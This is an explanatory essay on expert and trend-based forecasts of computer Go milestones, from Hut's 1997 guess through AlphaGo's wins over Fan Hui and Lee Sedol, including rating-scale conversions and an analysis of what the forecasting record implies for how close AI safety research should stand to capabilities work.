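# Expert forecasts of Go and other game-playing milestones, and the lessons drawn for AI safety research

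## Computer Go, the AlphaGo surprise and the argument built on it

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that computers would need about ten more years to beat professional players without a handicap. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, did it in less than two. In October 2015 it won all five games of a formal match against Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

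Coulom's guess was typical for the time. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the DeepMind paper that reported the win over Fan Hui, called it "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that specialists in computer games also expected to wait at least ten years, and that programs had long remained at strong amateur level. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), gave a similar account on the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible".

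These statements do not all concern the same milestone (a stated achievement whose date people can forecast and later check). The 2016 paper is about beating any professional in an even game on the full board, while Hassabis is writing about defeating a world champion, which is harder. The forecasts were also made at different times. Of the three works that Silver and colleagues cite for the belief, two appeared in 2000 and 2002, and anyone who said "at least a decade" then was right. Only the third, a magazine article from 2014, is recent enough for the match to contradict it.

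### Why chess methods failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19-line grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by surrounding them. Players score by enclosing territory, and the higher score wins.

The methods that succeeded at chess work by looking ahead. A program lists its possible moves, the replies, and the replies to those, building a tree of continuations as large as the hardware allows. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, which adds up the value of the pieces and adjusts for where they stand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored 200 million positions per second, according to Plaat.

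Go has far more possible continuations than chess. A game with *b* legal moves at each turn that lasts *d* turns can be played in roughly $b^d$ ways. Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns and Go at about 250 over 150 turns, which gives about $10^{123}$ sequences for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go. Go has fewer legal board positions than sequences. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of positions for the full board in *Combinatorics of Go*, and Hassabis gives the figure as $10^{170}$.

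Size was probably the lesser obstacle. In *Go-bot, go*, the computer-games researchers Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) called evaluation the bigger problem. A chess queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere on the board, but the value of a Go stone depends mostly on which groups of stones will survive a fight that may last another hundred moves. Nobody knew how to write that judgement down as a formula. A comparison in the same article supports this diagnosis. Go on a 9-by-9 board has fewer positions than chess ($10^{38}$ against $10^{45}$), yet in 2014 programs were far beyond humans at chess and only level with the best humans at 9-by-9 Go. Even that level came from a newer method than the one used in chess.

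### Ranks, handicap stones and ratings

Forecasts about Go usually refer to a player's rank. Beginners hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve. Strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. According to *Dan and Kyu ranks*, a guide from Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, amateur ranks run from 25 kyu to 8 dan, and the usual handicap is one stone for each rank of difference. The weaker player puts these stones on the board before the game begins. The number of stones also serves as a measure of strength, so a program that needs four stones to play evenly against a professional is about four amateur ranks weaker than the professional.

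By 2014, Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional after receiving a four-stone handicap. Schaeffer and colleagues judged that this put it at the level of a very strong amateur.

An Elo rating expresses strength as a number from which one can compute the chance that one player beats another. On the usual scale a player rated *D* points above an opponent wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

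A lead of 230 points therefore means winning 79% of games, which Silver and colleagues equate with roughly one amateur dan on a popular Go server. Other bodies space their scales differently. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* allots 100 points to each amateur grade and, provisionally, 30 to each professional one. Its formula for the chance that a player rated $r_1$ beats one rated $r_2$ simplifies to

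$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{3300 - r_1}{3300 - r_2}\right)^{7}}.$$

On this scale, the same gap in points gives the stronger player a better chance of winning near the top. A 2 dan amateur should beat a 1 dan amateur about 65% of the time, while a 7 dan should beat a 6 dan about 75% of the time. A 9 dan professional (2940 points) should beat a 2 dan professional (2730 points) about 96% of the time. Fan Hui was a 2 dan professional and Lee Sedol a 9 dan, so AlphaGo's win over Fan in October 2015 did not by itself show whether it would beat Lee in March. Comparing Elo points from two sources therefore requires checking that the scales match.

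### The methods in plain words

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the evaluation problem by replacing judgement with statistics. To assess a position, the program plays the game out to the end with random legal moves for both sides, notes who won, and does this again many thousands of times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, move A looks better. Schaeffer and colleagues break the procedure into four steps that the program repeats until time runs out:

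1. Walk down the tree of continuations from the current position to a candidate position at its edge.
2. Play a random game from there.
3. Update the win counts of every position along the path, and forget the rest of the random game.
4. Add a new position to the tree.

The skill lies in choosing which moves to follow down the tree. A good program spends most of its simulations on moves that have done well so far, but keeps some for moves it has barely tried. At the end it usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 trials are better evidence than 7 wins in 10. Programmers applied the method to Go in the mid-2000s, and it made programs much stronger within a few years. In 2009 one of them, Fuego, beat a world-class professional in an even game on the 9-by-9 board.

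A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers that feed into one another. Training compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts the values slightly each time to reduce the error. Game programs can use such networks in two roles. A policy network takes a position and suggests likely good moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so alternatives. A value network takes a position and estimates who is winning, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. Together they reduce the breadth and depth of the tree, the two quantities that make $b^d$ so large.

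The desired output can come from records of human play or from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its own actions, so that moves that led to wins become more likely and moves that led to losses less likely. In self-play, the program generates these games by playing versions of itself, as many times as the hardware permits. All of these methods existed before 2015. Plaat describes a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that combined a small neural network with self-play and reached the level of the best humans in 1992. But he says most people in the field thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games until a system learned to play Atari video games from the screen image in 2013.

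### The results in order

- October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in London, between the 5th and the 9th. The match took place behind closed doors, and the public learned of it on 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced both the result and the coming match with Lee Sedol.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. The last game was on the 15th. Lee had 18 international titles, though Go has no official world ranking, and Plaat counts him among the four best players of the time.
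- May 2017: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, whom Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, describe as the world number one, in three straight games at Wuzhen in China. Many had thought such a win would take decades, according to Reuters' *Google's AlphaGo beats Chinese Go master with third straight win* (2017).
- October 2017: DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play without any human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Partly for that reason Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates top human-level play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs passed human beginners.
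- December 2017: Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which applied one self-play method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). With 5,000 specialised chips generating its games, it overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight.
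- 2018: OpenAI Five, a program from the American company OpenAI, played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five who see only part of the map. It won a public best-of-three against strong players, four of whom had played professionally, though it lost the third game after the audience had picked its characters to its disadvantage, as OpenAI reported. It then lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament.
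- April 2019: OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games on the 13th, the date in *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019). This version could play only 17 of the game's many characters, according to OpenAI (2019), so the milestone it reached was a restricted form of the game.
- 2019: AlphaStar was DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in real time with a partly hidden map. By April it had beaten good professionals in private and lost its live match, as OpenAI noted when comparing the two projects.

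### The argument about safety research

The AlphaGo surprise also serves as evidence in a dispute about how to do AI safety research, the work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. The dispute is over how near such work should stand to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more or to do it better. The case for standing near runs like this:

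1. Experts missed the date. People who knew computer Go well expected a program to beat professionals about ten years later than one did.
2. People closer to the work saw more. Those who were building the new systems had evidence that others lacked, and expected the milestone sooner.
3. Safety research depends on knowing what is coming. A researcher who is ten years out will prepare for the wrong systems.
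4. Safety research depends on handling real systems, because a method for making them behave needs a system to try it on.
5. So safety researchers need hands-on contact with capabilities research.

Premise 1 proves little alone. If the builders were as surprised as everyone else, being close to the work did not help, and the lesson would be to distrust forecast dates. The historical part of the argument therefore depends on premise 2. Coulom is a difficult case for that premise because he had spent years building Go programs and still guessed ten years. Perhaps he was close to the wrong work, the older search methods, but then the premise needs to specify which work a person should have been close to and whether anyone could have known that beforehand. Premise 4 could be true even if every forecast had been perfect, and AlphaGo is no evidence for it.

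The conclusion is also vague, because "hands-on contact" covers very different activities. Three degrees of closeness are worth separating, and the Go of 2015 has an example of each:

- Following the literature: reading the papers and results that other people publish. Anyone could read the research on predicting expert moves with neural networks.
- Experimenting with existing systems: running, testing and modifying programs that somebody else has built. Pachi and Fuego, two of the stronger Go programs, were open source.
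- Building frontier systems: working on the most capable programs before anyone outside has seen them, as the AlphaGo team did.

The premises may support one of these and not another. If a careful reader of the published papers could have seen AlphaGo coming, then premises 2 and 3 justify only following the literature. If the decisive evidence lay in DeepMind's unpublished test games, neither reading papers nor experimenting with Pachi would have been enough, and only people on the team, or those who heard from them, could have seen it coming. Premise 4 supports at least experimenting with existing systems. It supports building frontier systems only if the problems that matter don't appear in weaker ones. Unlike reading papers, building frontier systems also helps bring about the capabilities that safety researchers are trying to prepare for.

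## What individual experts predicted about Go

The Go predictions that people quote come mostly from press interviews and conference talks. Few of the speakers gave a probability, and several did not say which human players the computer would have to beat.

### From 1997 to 2012

The longest forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of Go. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and he thought it might take even longer. His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

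Go programs were very weak at the time. In *Computer Go Research*, slides from a later talk, Müller (2015) recalls a 1998 game in which he gave one of the strongest programs a head start of 29 stones and still won by six points. That program's author, David Fotland, also spoke to the New York Times reporter in 1997 and called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", but the article gives no date from him. The astrophysicist, Hut, did give a number, and it was still being repeated in 2014, when another writer, excerpted in the blog post *Notch one more for computers*, repeated the hundred-year sentence and attributed it to the newspaper article instead of to Hut.

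Ten years after Hut, Deep Blue's chief engineer made a much shorter forecast. Hsu (2007), in *Cracking Go*, believed that engineers could build "a world-champion-level Go machine" within ten years by the method that had worked for chess. He had a stake in the idea, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing to test it. His argument had three steps:

1. Shrink the tree. Go offers about 200 moves per turn. One standard technique drops a move as soon as the program knows that another is better, which cuts the effective number of moves to about its square root. A second technique abandons a line when one side would still stand well after skipping a turn. Together they bring the number down to about the fourth root, $200^{1/4} \approx 3.8$, so a machine no faster than Deep Blue could look 12 moves ahead.
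2. Make evaluation affordable. Working out whether a single group of stones will survive can take up to a million positions. But most fights occupy a small part of the board, so the program can store the answer and reuse it until something nearby changes.
3. Add speed. Newer chips, hundreds of them in parallel and ten more years of hardware progress each offered a factor of about 100, which made a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

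Hsu was right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years after his prediction, but he was wrong about the method. AlphaGo relied on neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search. Levinovitz (2014) recalled in *The Mystery of Go*, an article for *Wired*, that Hsu had speculated that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans. A blogger who answered Hsu in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* thought Monte Carlo was obviously the more promising direction. It is hard to know how much credit Hsu deserves for a correct date based on the wrong method.

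By 2012, Monte Carlo programs played Go like strong amateurs. A reinforcement learning textbook published that year discussed the game in a chapter on the future of the field. The chapter said that "RL methods can hardly be employed well for playing such games" because it was so difficult to represent and learn a value function, which estimates how good each position is. It gave no date, but added that it would be very interesting to find learning methods that approximated this function accurately and still ran fast. AlphaGo's value network later fit that description fairly well.

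In June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Some 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. When one panel discussed Go, the moderator turned first to Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system and pioneered computer chess. Thompson recalled that participants at a world computer chess championship around 1980 had guessed when a computer would beat the world champion, and said that everyone except him had been far too optimistic. His own guess, 2011, was 14 years later than Deep Blue's win, but the story still served as a warning against optimism.

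The moderator then called out numbers of years, starting at 90 and going down by tens, and people in the hall raised their hands. A fair number chose ten. When the moderator asked who thought less than ten, one man raised his hand, and the audience laughed. He said he based his estimate on progress in areas such as analyzing facial expressions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later.

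The count of raised hands is hard to interpret. Some people raised a hand at 50 years after not raising one at 90, so they must have understood "50 years" as "in about 50 years", not "within 50 years". Somebody who expected a win in eight years could have raised a hand at ten and lowered it at "less than ten", thinking the moderator now meant something very soon. Many people never raised a hand. The guests were also famous mostly for other things, such as cryptography and the internet, and they had just heard an authority on computer chess advise caution.

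### The last two years before AlphaGo

Coulom had worked much more closely on the problem. In the spring of 2014 Levinovitz went to a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, where the best programs then played professionals with a handicap. After the match he asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought ten years might prove too optimistic, and he reported that many Go players doubted computers would ever do so.

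One reader of a blog that excerpted the article asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is close to AlphaGo's approach. The reader predicted that this approach "would not achieve state-of-the-art results in playing Go".

That July, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they believed programs would "eventually" play Go as well as the best humans, but they named no year. They noted that progress had slowed after the rapid gains that followed the introduction of Monte Carlo methods. They also saw little success so far for machine learning in competitions where a program receives only the rules of an unfamiliar game. Some entrants might learn by playing against themselves, but this had not proved effective.

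Others expected faster progress. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) recalls asking Michael Bowling at a 2015 conference how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said five years at most. Brundage also relays Alex Champandard's report that game AI experts, meeting roughly a year before the Fan Hui news, generally agreed that "a concerted effort by Google or others" could speed up progress in Go. Well before the news, Brundage and others had written on Twitter that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified.

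The experts at Champandard's meeting had made a conditional forecast, and the condition may explain some of the disagreement. One or two people typically wrote a Go program, on modest hardware, whereas DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. Coulom did not say what size of project his ten-year guess assumed, and it could be a sensible guess for a small project but a poor one for a project like AlphaGo. Another reader of the 2014 blog post also guessed ten years, and called the date hard to predict because budgets for Go research were so small.

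Müller's talk at a 2015 games conference, shortly before the Fan Hui match, is probably the best record of how the problem looked to a specialist outside DeepMind. Programs sometimes beat professionals when given four handicap stones and lost when given three. The day before the talk, two professionals had beaten Zen, one of the strongest programs, after giving it four stones. Müller listed winning a match against top human players among the challenges ahead. He cited games researcher Simon Lucas's forecast of less than ten years and invited the audience to make their own forecasts.

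Müller then warned that it might not happen at all, and gave shogi and Chinese chess as examples. He may have meant that people might never arrange a match with the top players, rather than that the programs were too weak, because the 2014 article he wrote with Schaeffer and Kishimoto already rated Chinese chess programs on a par with the best professionals.

Müller also listed combining neural networks with tree search as an open challenge. He had tried adding a network from other researchers to Fuego, his university's Go program. Without search, the network played "much nicer looking" Go than Fuego but made a few blunders per game, and Müller asked how to bring its "slow but strong" judgement into the search. He also regretted that there was no coordinated effort to build a top program, though DeepMind was making one at the time. He cited a paper on move prediction by a group that included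 Aja Huang and David Silver, two of AlphaGo's lead developers, and had published with Huang in 2013, but nothing in his slides suggests that he knew how far their work had progressed.

The table below lists the forecasts that included a number. The last column shows the time from each forecast until AlphaGo beat Fan Hui or, if the forecaster meant the very best players, until it beat Lee Sedol.

| Date | Who | Connection to computer Go | Event | Forecast | Result |
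|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Hut | Astrophysicist, fan of Go | A computer beats humans | Perhaps 100 years or more | 18 years; over 80 years too late |
| October 2007 | Hsu | Built Deep Blue, starting a Go project | World-champion level | Within 10 years | 8½ years; correct |
| June 2012 | Turing centenary audience | Mostly known for other fields | A computer wins at Go | Hands at many points from 90 years down; one person under 10 | 3 years 4 months; only the one person clearly right |
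| May 2014 | Coulom | Wrote Crazy Stone | A win without a handicap | Maybe 10 years | 17 months; about 8½ years too late |
| Early 2015 | Bowling | Expert on poker programs | Superhuman play | At most 5 years | About 14 months; correct |
| 2015 | Lucas, cited by Müller | Games researcher | A match win over top players | Under 10 years | Within a year; correct but loose |

Among these forecasters, those closer to computer Go were not more accurate. Coulom, who wrote Go programs, missed by more than eight years, while Hsu and Bowling, who had succeeded in other games, were right. But these forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, and they remain on record for very different reasons.

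### What the quotations are worth

Journalists print the quotes that make a good story, and later writers shorten them further. Big Think summarised the *Wired* article as "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out". It left out Coulom's "maybe" and his dislike of predictions, and attributed one man's forecast to several experts. Silver and colleagues cited the same *Wired* article, from 2014, when they wrote that people had thought the feat at least a decade away. Much of the recent written evidence for that belief therefore comes from a single hedged answer that Coulom gave after a match.

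Coulom was talking about a win without a handicap, but *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Google, 2016) said the victory over Lee Sedol, a harder milestone, came "a decade earlier than many predicted".

Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go before AlphaGo, and a large survey of AI researchers came only in 2016. He suspected that the pessimistic quotations were cherry-picked. His own examples have a similar weakness, because he published Bowling's estimate and Champandard's recollection after the Fan Hui result was known, when people had more reason to remember correct forecasts. Unlike the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, most of the people quoted did not base their forecasts on the programs' past ratings.

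Still, when DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, several people said they had expected it to take longer. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn 2016), the IBM researcher Francesca Rossi said, "We did not expect this to happen so soon," and the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Toby Manning, who refereed the match and was treasurer of the British Go Association, told *Nature*, in an article that also appeared in Scientific American as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that the feeling among players had been "another 10 years or so". He had expected Fan Hui to win, and so had Fan. These are recollections, but people seldom claim mistakes they didn't make, so many experts probably did expect to wait about a decade. The recollections don't show what share of the field held that view.

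### Forecasts of the match with Lee Sedol

The evidence improves in the winter of 2015–16, because people began to record probabilities before the event. On 22 December 2015, Adrian posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. AlphaGo had beaten the professional Fan Hui in private two months earlier. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the combined forecast was 30% before the news of that match and 90% afterwards.

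A 30% chance of a win in a single year is less pessimistic than it looks, because the average wait would be a little over three years if the chance stayed the same every year. On the same assumption, a 50% chance of a win within ten years works out to only about 7% per year.

The news also started an argument about whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol in March. Jonathan Schaeffer told *Nature* that he would bet on Lee Sedol. He thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, but pointed out that Deep Blue's line of machines had started beating chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 and had taken eight more years to beat Kasparov. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance after learning more about AlphaGo, and said that Lee Sedol doubted the program was his equal. Silver, who was helping to build AlphaGo, said the team would be "very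 disappointed" to lose. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

Amateur Go players mostly backed Lee. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poll Uberdude (2016) ran on one of their forums, 80 of 113 votes went to Lee, 23 to AlphaGo and ten to "too close to call". Some of those votes were cast after the match. Uberdude congratulated seven people on picking the exact score when the match ended, but that score later had 12 votes. Without those five extra votes, AlphaGo's share falls from 20% to 17%.

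The forum members had reasons for backing Lee, and two of their calculations can be combined to estimate AlphaGo's chances against him. One member noted that a ranking site gave Fan Hui about a 3% chance of winning a single game against Lee, which makes Lee's odds against Fan about 32 to 1. Another asked how strong AlphaGo would have to be for a 5–0 win over Fan to be an even bet. If AlphaGo wins each game with probability *p*, then $p^5 = 0.5$ and *p* is about 87%, or odds of 6.7 to 1. On an Elo scale, dividing AlphaGo's odds against Fan by Lee's gives AlphaGo odds of roughly 0.21 to 1 against Lee, which is a 17% chance per game and about a 4% chance of winning at least three games out of five.

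AlphaGo might have been stronger than this, since a 5–0 score sets no upper limit on its strength. It might also have been weaker, because Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. Either way, the October version looked unlikely to beat Lee, and a forecast for March depended mostly on how much the program would improve in five months, which only DeepMind could measure.

Forecasters disagreed about what outsiders could infer from DeepMind's behavior. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that calls its most successful past participants superforecasters. One superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning and later lowered it to 5%, according to his exchange with another user on the site. He argued that chess programs had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to the defeat of Kasparov. He also relied on commentary by the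 Go professional Myungwan Kim, who had found typical computer weaknesses in AlphaGo's play and expected it to stop improving if it played mainly against itself.

The other user replied that DeepMind had chosen the date and offered a million-dollar prize, and asked why it would do that in March with a 5% chance of winning when it could have waited until May. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into the team's actions, but Brundage thought they were informative. He noted that Hassabis seemed confident and could see how the current program did against the October version. On the eve of the match, Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance".

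A second superforecaster gave a probability of 8%. When asked whether he would bet on it, he admitted on Good Judgment Open that part of that number was "playing the game", since the site scores its users against one another. At least one of the very low forecasts therefore did not fully reflect what the forecaster believed.

The crowd as a whole expected AlphaGo to win. Good Judgment Open's question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters, and AlphaGo became the favourite a week later. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the forecast for an AlphaGo victory was about 65% there and 64% on Metaculus. Good Judgment Open's final figure of 98% dates from 12 March, the day of AlphaGo's third straight win, so it doesn't show foresight. When Lee was two games down, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in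 any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one of them, equivalent to about 9% per game, and he won the fourth game.

Years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said in a debate about AI forecasting that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had not disagreed at the time. Another participant looked up the old predictions and found the 65% and 64% forecasts. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only superforecasters, and pointed to the man whose forecast had been 10%. Some superforecasters did hold such views, but two examples do not establish the group's average. Another participant suggested that Yudkowsky might have been thinking of the December 2015 Metaculus question, where the forecast was far lower until the Fan Hui news. That news, in January, was the big surprise for users of the forecasting sites, and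 by March they thought AlphaGo would probably win.

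## Forecasts from the measured strength of Go programs

Years before the news of the Fan Hui match, anyone could have used the results of Go programs against people to estimate when programs would match the best humans. The calculation needs three numbers, each harder to estimate than it looks: the strength of the best program, the number of stones it gains per year, and the number of stones between it and the best humans.

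### Measuring strength from games against people

The record of Go programs' strength comes from exhibition games against strong players, usually with a handicap, and from ranks the programs earned on internet servers such as KGS by playing anyone who accepted a game.

Nick Wedd collected the exhibition games on a website, and computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots them by date from 1989 on. To put every game on one scale, Wedd made some assumptions:

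- One stone means the same at every level, and one amateur rank equals one stone.
- One professional rank equals a third of a stone. A 1 dan professional stands at amateur 6⅓ dan, so a 9 dan professional stands at 9 dan.
- A handicap of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½ stones.

A single game only loosely bounds a program's strength. At the end of 1997, three trainee professionals, whom Wedd counted as 6 dan amateurs, each gave the program Handtalk 11 stones, and two of them lost. A 6 dan who gives away 11 stones is in effect playing at about 6 kyu. For each of Handtalk's two wins, Wedd shaded the graph from 7 kyu downwards, because the program was probably not that weak. For its loss, he shaded the graph from 5 kyu upwards, because it was probably not that strong. Many such overlapping bands produce a rough curve.

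Wedd acknowledged several weaknesses in the data. The programs ran on hardware ranging from a two-core laptop to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. The human ranks came from several national and online systems, and he treated nearly all of them alike. The program that played in an exhibition might also have been a rank or so weaker than the best one at the time.

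People also learn how to beat a particular program. In 1995, two trainee professionals who had played Handtalk only once before lost to it after giving it 13 stones. In 1998, Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player at 5 kyu, gave it 20 stones and won, according to the table of matches on computer-go.info. He had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, though he may also have faced a weaker commercial version. Wedd thought that learning a program's weaknesses mattered less from 2008, because Monte Carlo programs play partly at random and are harder to trap.

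The clearest server record is for Zen, a program by Yoji Ojima. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives its KGS rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. These ranks depend on the time limit, because people blunder when they have only seconds to move. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (June 2011), yoyoma reported that Zen already held 5 dan in fast games, and that programs typically lost about one stone of strength in slower ones.

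A 1997 bet had tested a much longer forecast. The best programs were then around 1 kyu, and Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when one would reach 1 dan. John Tromp thought the answers too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011, as computer-go.info recounts. In December 2010 Tromp, by then a European 2 dan, won the bet by beating the program Many Faces of Go in four straight games. American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) announced a second match, against Zen, which Tromp lost three games to one thirteen months after the first. His forecast held for more than 13 years, but only narrowly. He may also have been lucky in his opponent, because Zen was probably the stronger program in 2010 and its author had chosen not to enter it.

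### Extending the line to the best players

Grace's 2013 review, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared several records and put the rate of progress at about one stone a year. Zen's rise on KGS was close to one dan a year. In an older series of contests, a Taiwanese foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals with ever smaller handicaps. That record improved by slightly less than a stone a year on average, with a gain of four stones in one year and none in three others. Grace also cited a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, that data from before programs played on KGS are poor.

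If a program is *g* stones behind the best humans at time $t_0$ and gains *r* stones per year, it catches up at

$$t = t_0 + \frac{g}{r}.$$

If Zen was 5 dan in mid-2012, it was four stones weaker than a top professional, who is 9 dan on Wedd's scale. A more cautious estimate of the gap is five stones. At a gain of one stone a year, Zen would catch up in mid-2016 if the gap was four stones, or mid-2017 if it was five. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a few months before the earlier date.

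A match in March 2012 supports the estimated size of the gap. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional, with five handicap stones and then with four, winning the second game by 20 points, American Go E-Journal reported. By Wedd's rule, four stones are worth 3½ ranks, which would put Zen at 5½ dan or better that day.

At least one person, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, made such a forecast in advance. In 2011 he extended the trend and expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years, the time it would take to close a four-stone gap at one stone a year. Brundage, who reports the forecast, counts it as one year off.

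Nick Bostrom used the same rate but forecast a far later date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that programs had lately improved by about one dan a year and, at that pace, "might beat the human world champion in about a decade." That implies a gap of about ten dan, and his date was later because this gap was wider. He may have reached it by counting ranks, since the two steps from 5 dan to 7 dan amateur and the nine professional ranks add up to eleven. On Wedd's scale, however, all nine professional ranks fit into less than three stones.

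The conversion between rating systems could also shift the date by a couple of years. In the comments under the 2012 blog post, two players argued that 5 dan on KGS was equivalent to only about 3 dan in Europe, and the blogger conceded the point. Their conversion widens the gap to six stones and moves the date to mid-2018. But Computer-go.info described the KGS scale as only slightly weaker than the European one. The difference between fast and slow games adds another stone of uncertainty, or another year at this rate.

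A subtler problem is that a stone does not always represent the same gain in winning chances. According to gennan, in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a forum discussion, one rank spans about 50 Elo points near 10 kyu, 100 near 1 dan and 200 near 7 dan. A program that gains one stone every year therefore gains Elo points faster and faster. If it instead gained a steady 100 points a year, about one rank at 1 dan, the four stones from 5 dan to 9 dan, at 200 points each, would take eight years, from 2012 to 2020. The 2012 data did not show whether programs would improve more steadily in stones or in Elo points.

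| Starting point | Gap | Assumed rate | Date of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen at 5 dan, mid-2012 | 4 stones | 1 stone a year | Mid-2016 |
| The same | 5 stones | 1 stone a year | Mid-2017 |
| The same, with KGS 5 dan worth European 3 dan | 6 stones | 1 stone a year | Mid-2018 |
| The same as the first row, measured in Elo | 800 points | 100 points a year | Mid-2020 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | About 10 dan (implied) | 1 dan a year | About 2024 |
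| Handicap games of 2015 | About 4 stones | 1 stone a year | About 2019 |

### The slowdown after 2012

The last row of the table needs explaining because the gap had barely changed by 2015, when it should have shrunk to one or two stones. In March 2015, Cho Chikun, a 9 dan professional, beat Crazy Stone after giving it three stones and lost to another program, DolBaram, after giving it four. In a series later that year, Zen lost two games to a 6 dan professional with four stones and won one with five. In 2012, programs were already winning some games and losing others with four stones.

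Go players had not expected the stall. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) asked forum members how soon a program would hold 7 dan, after Zen reached 6 dan in fast games in March 2012. Of 27 voters, 22 said within two years, and one member remarked that even two years would be a major slowdown. Zen took three years and ten months, until late January 2016, and nobody had chosen the option for three to five years.

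A forecaster in 2015 who applied the long-run rate of improvement to the remaining gap would have predicted 2019, about three years too late. One who looked only at games since 2012 would have seen hardly any progress and could have chosen almost any date. Coulom's 2014 guess of ten years implied closing a four-stone gap at 0.4 stones a year, which is slower than the long-run rate but faster than programs had improved since 2012. He gave no calculation, but his guess was not obviously inconsistent with the data he had.

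The stall also makes the success of the 2012 extrapolation look partly accidental. Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, is at 6⅔ dan on Wedd's scale. A line from 5 dan in mid-2012 passes that level in early 2014, when programs still needed about four stones against top professionals, and a year and a half before AlphaGo beat him. The same line reaches Lee Sedol's level a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee. The date for Lee was nearly right because programs fell behind the trend for three years and AlphaGo then more than made up the difference.

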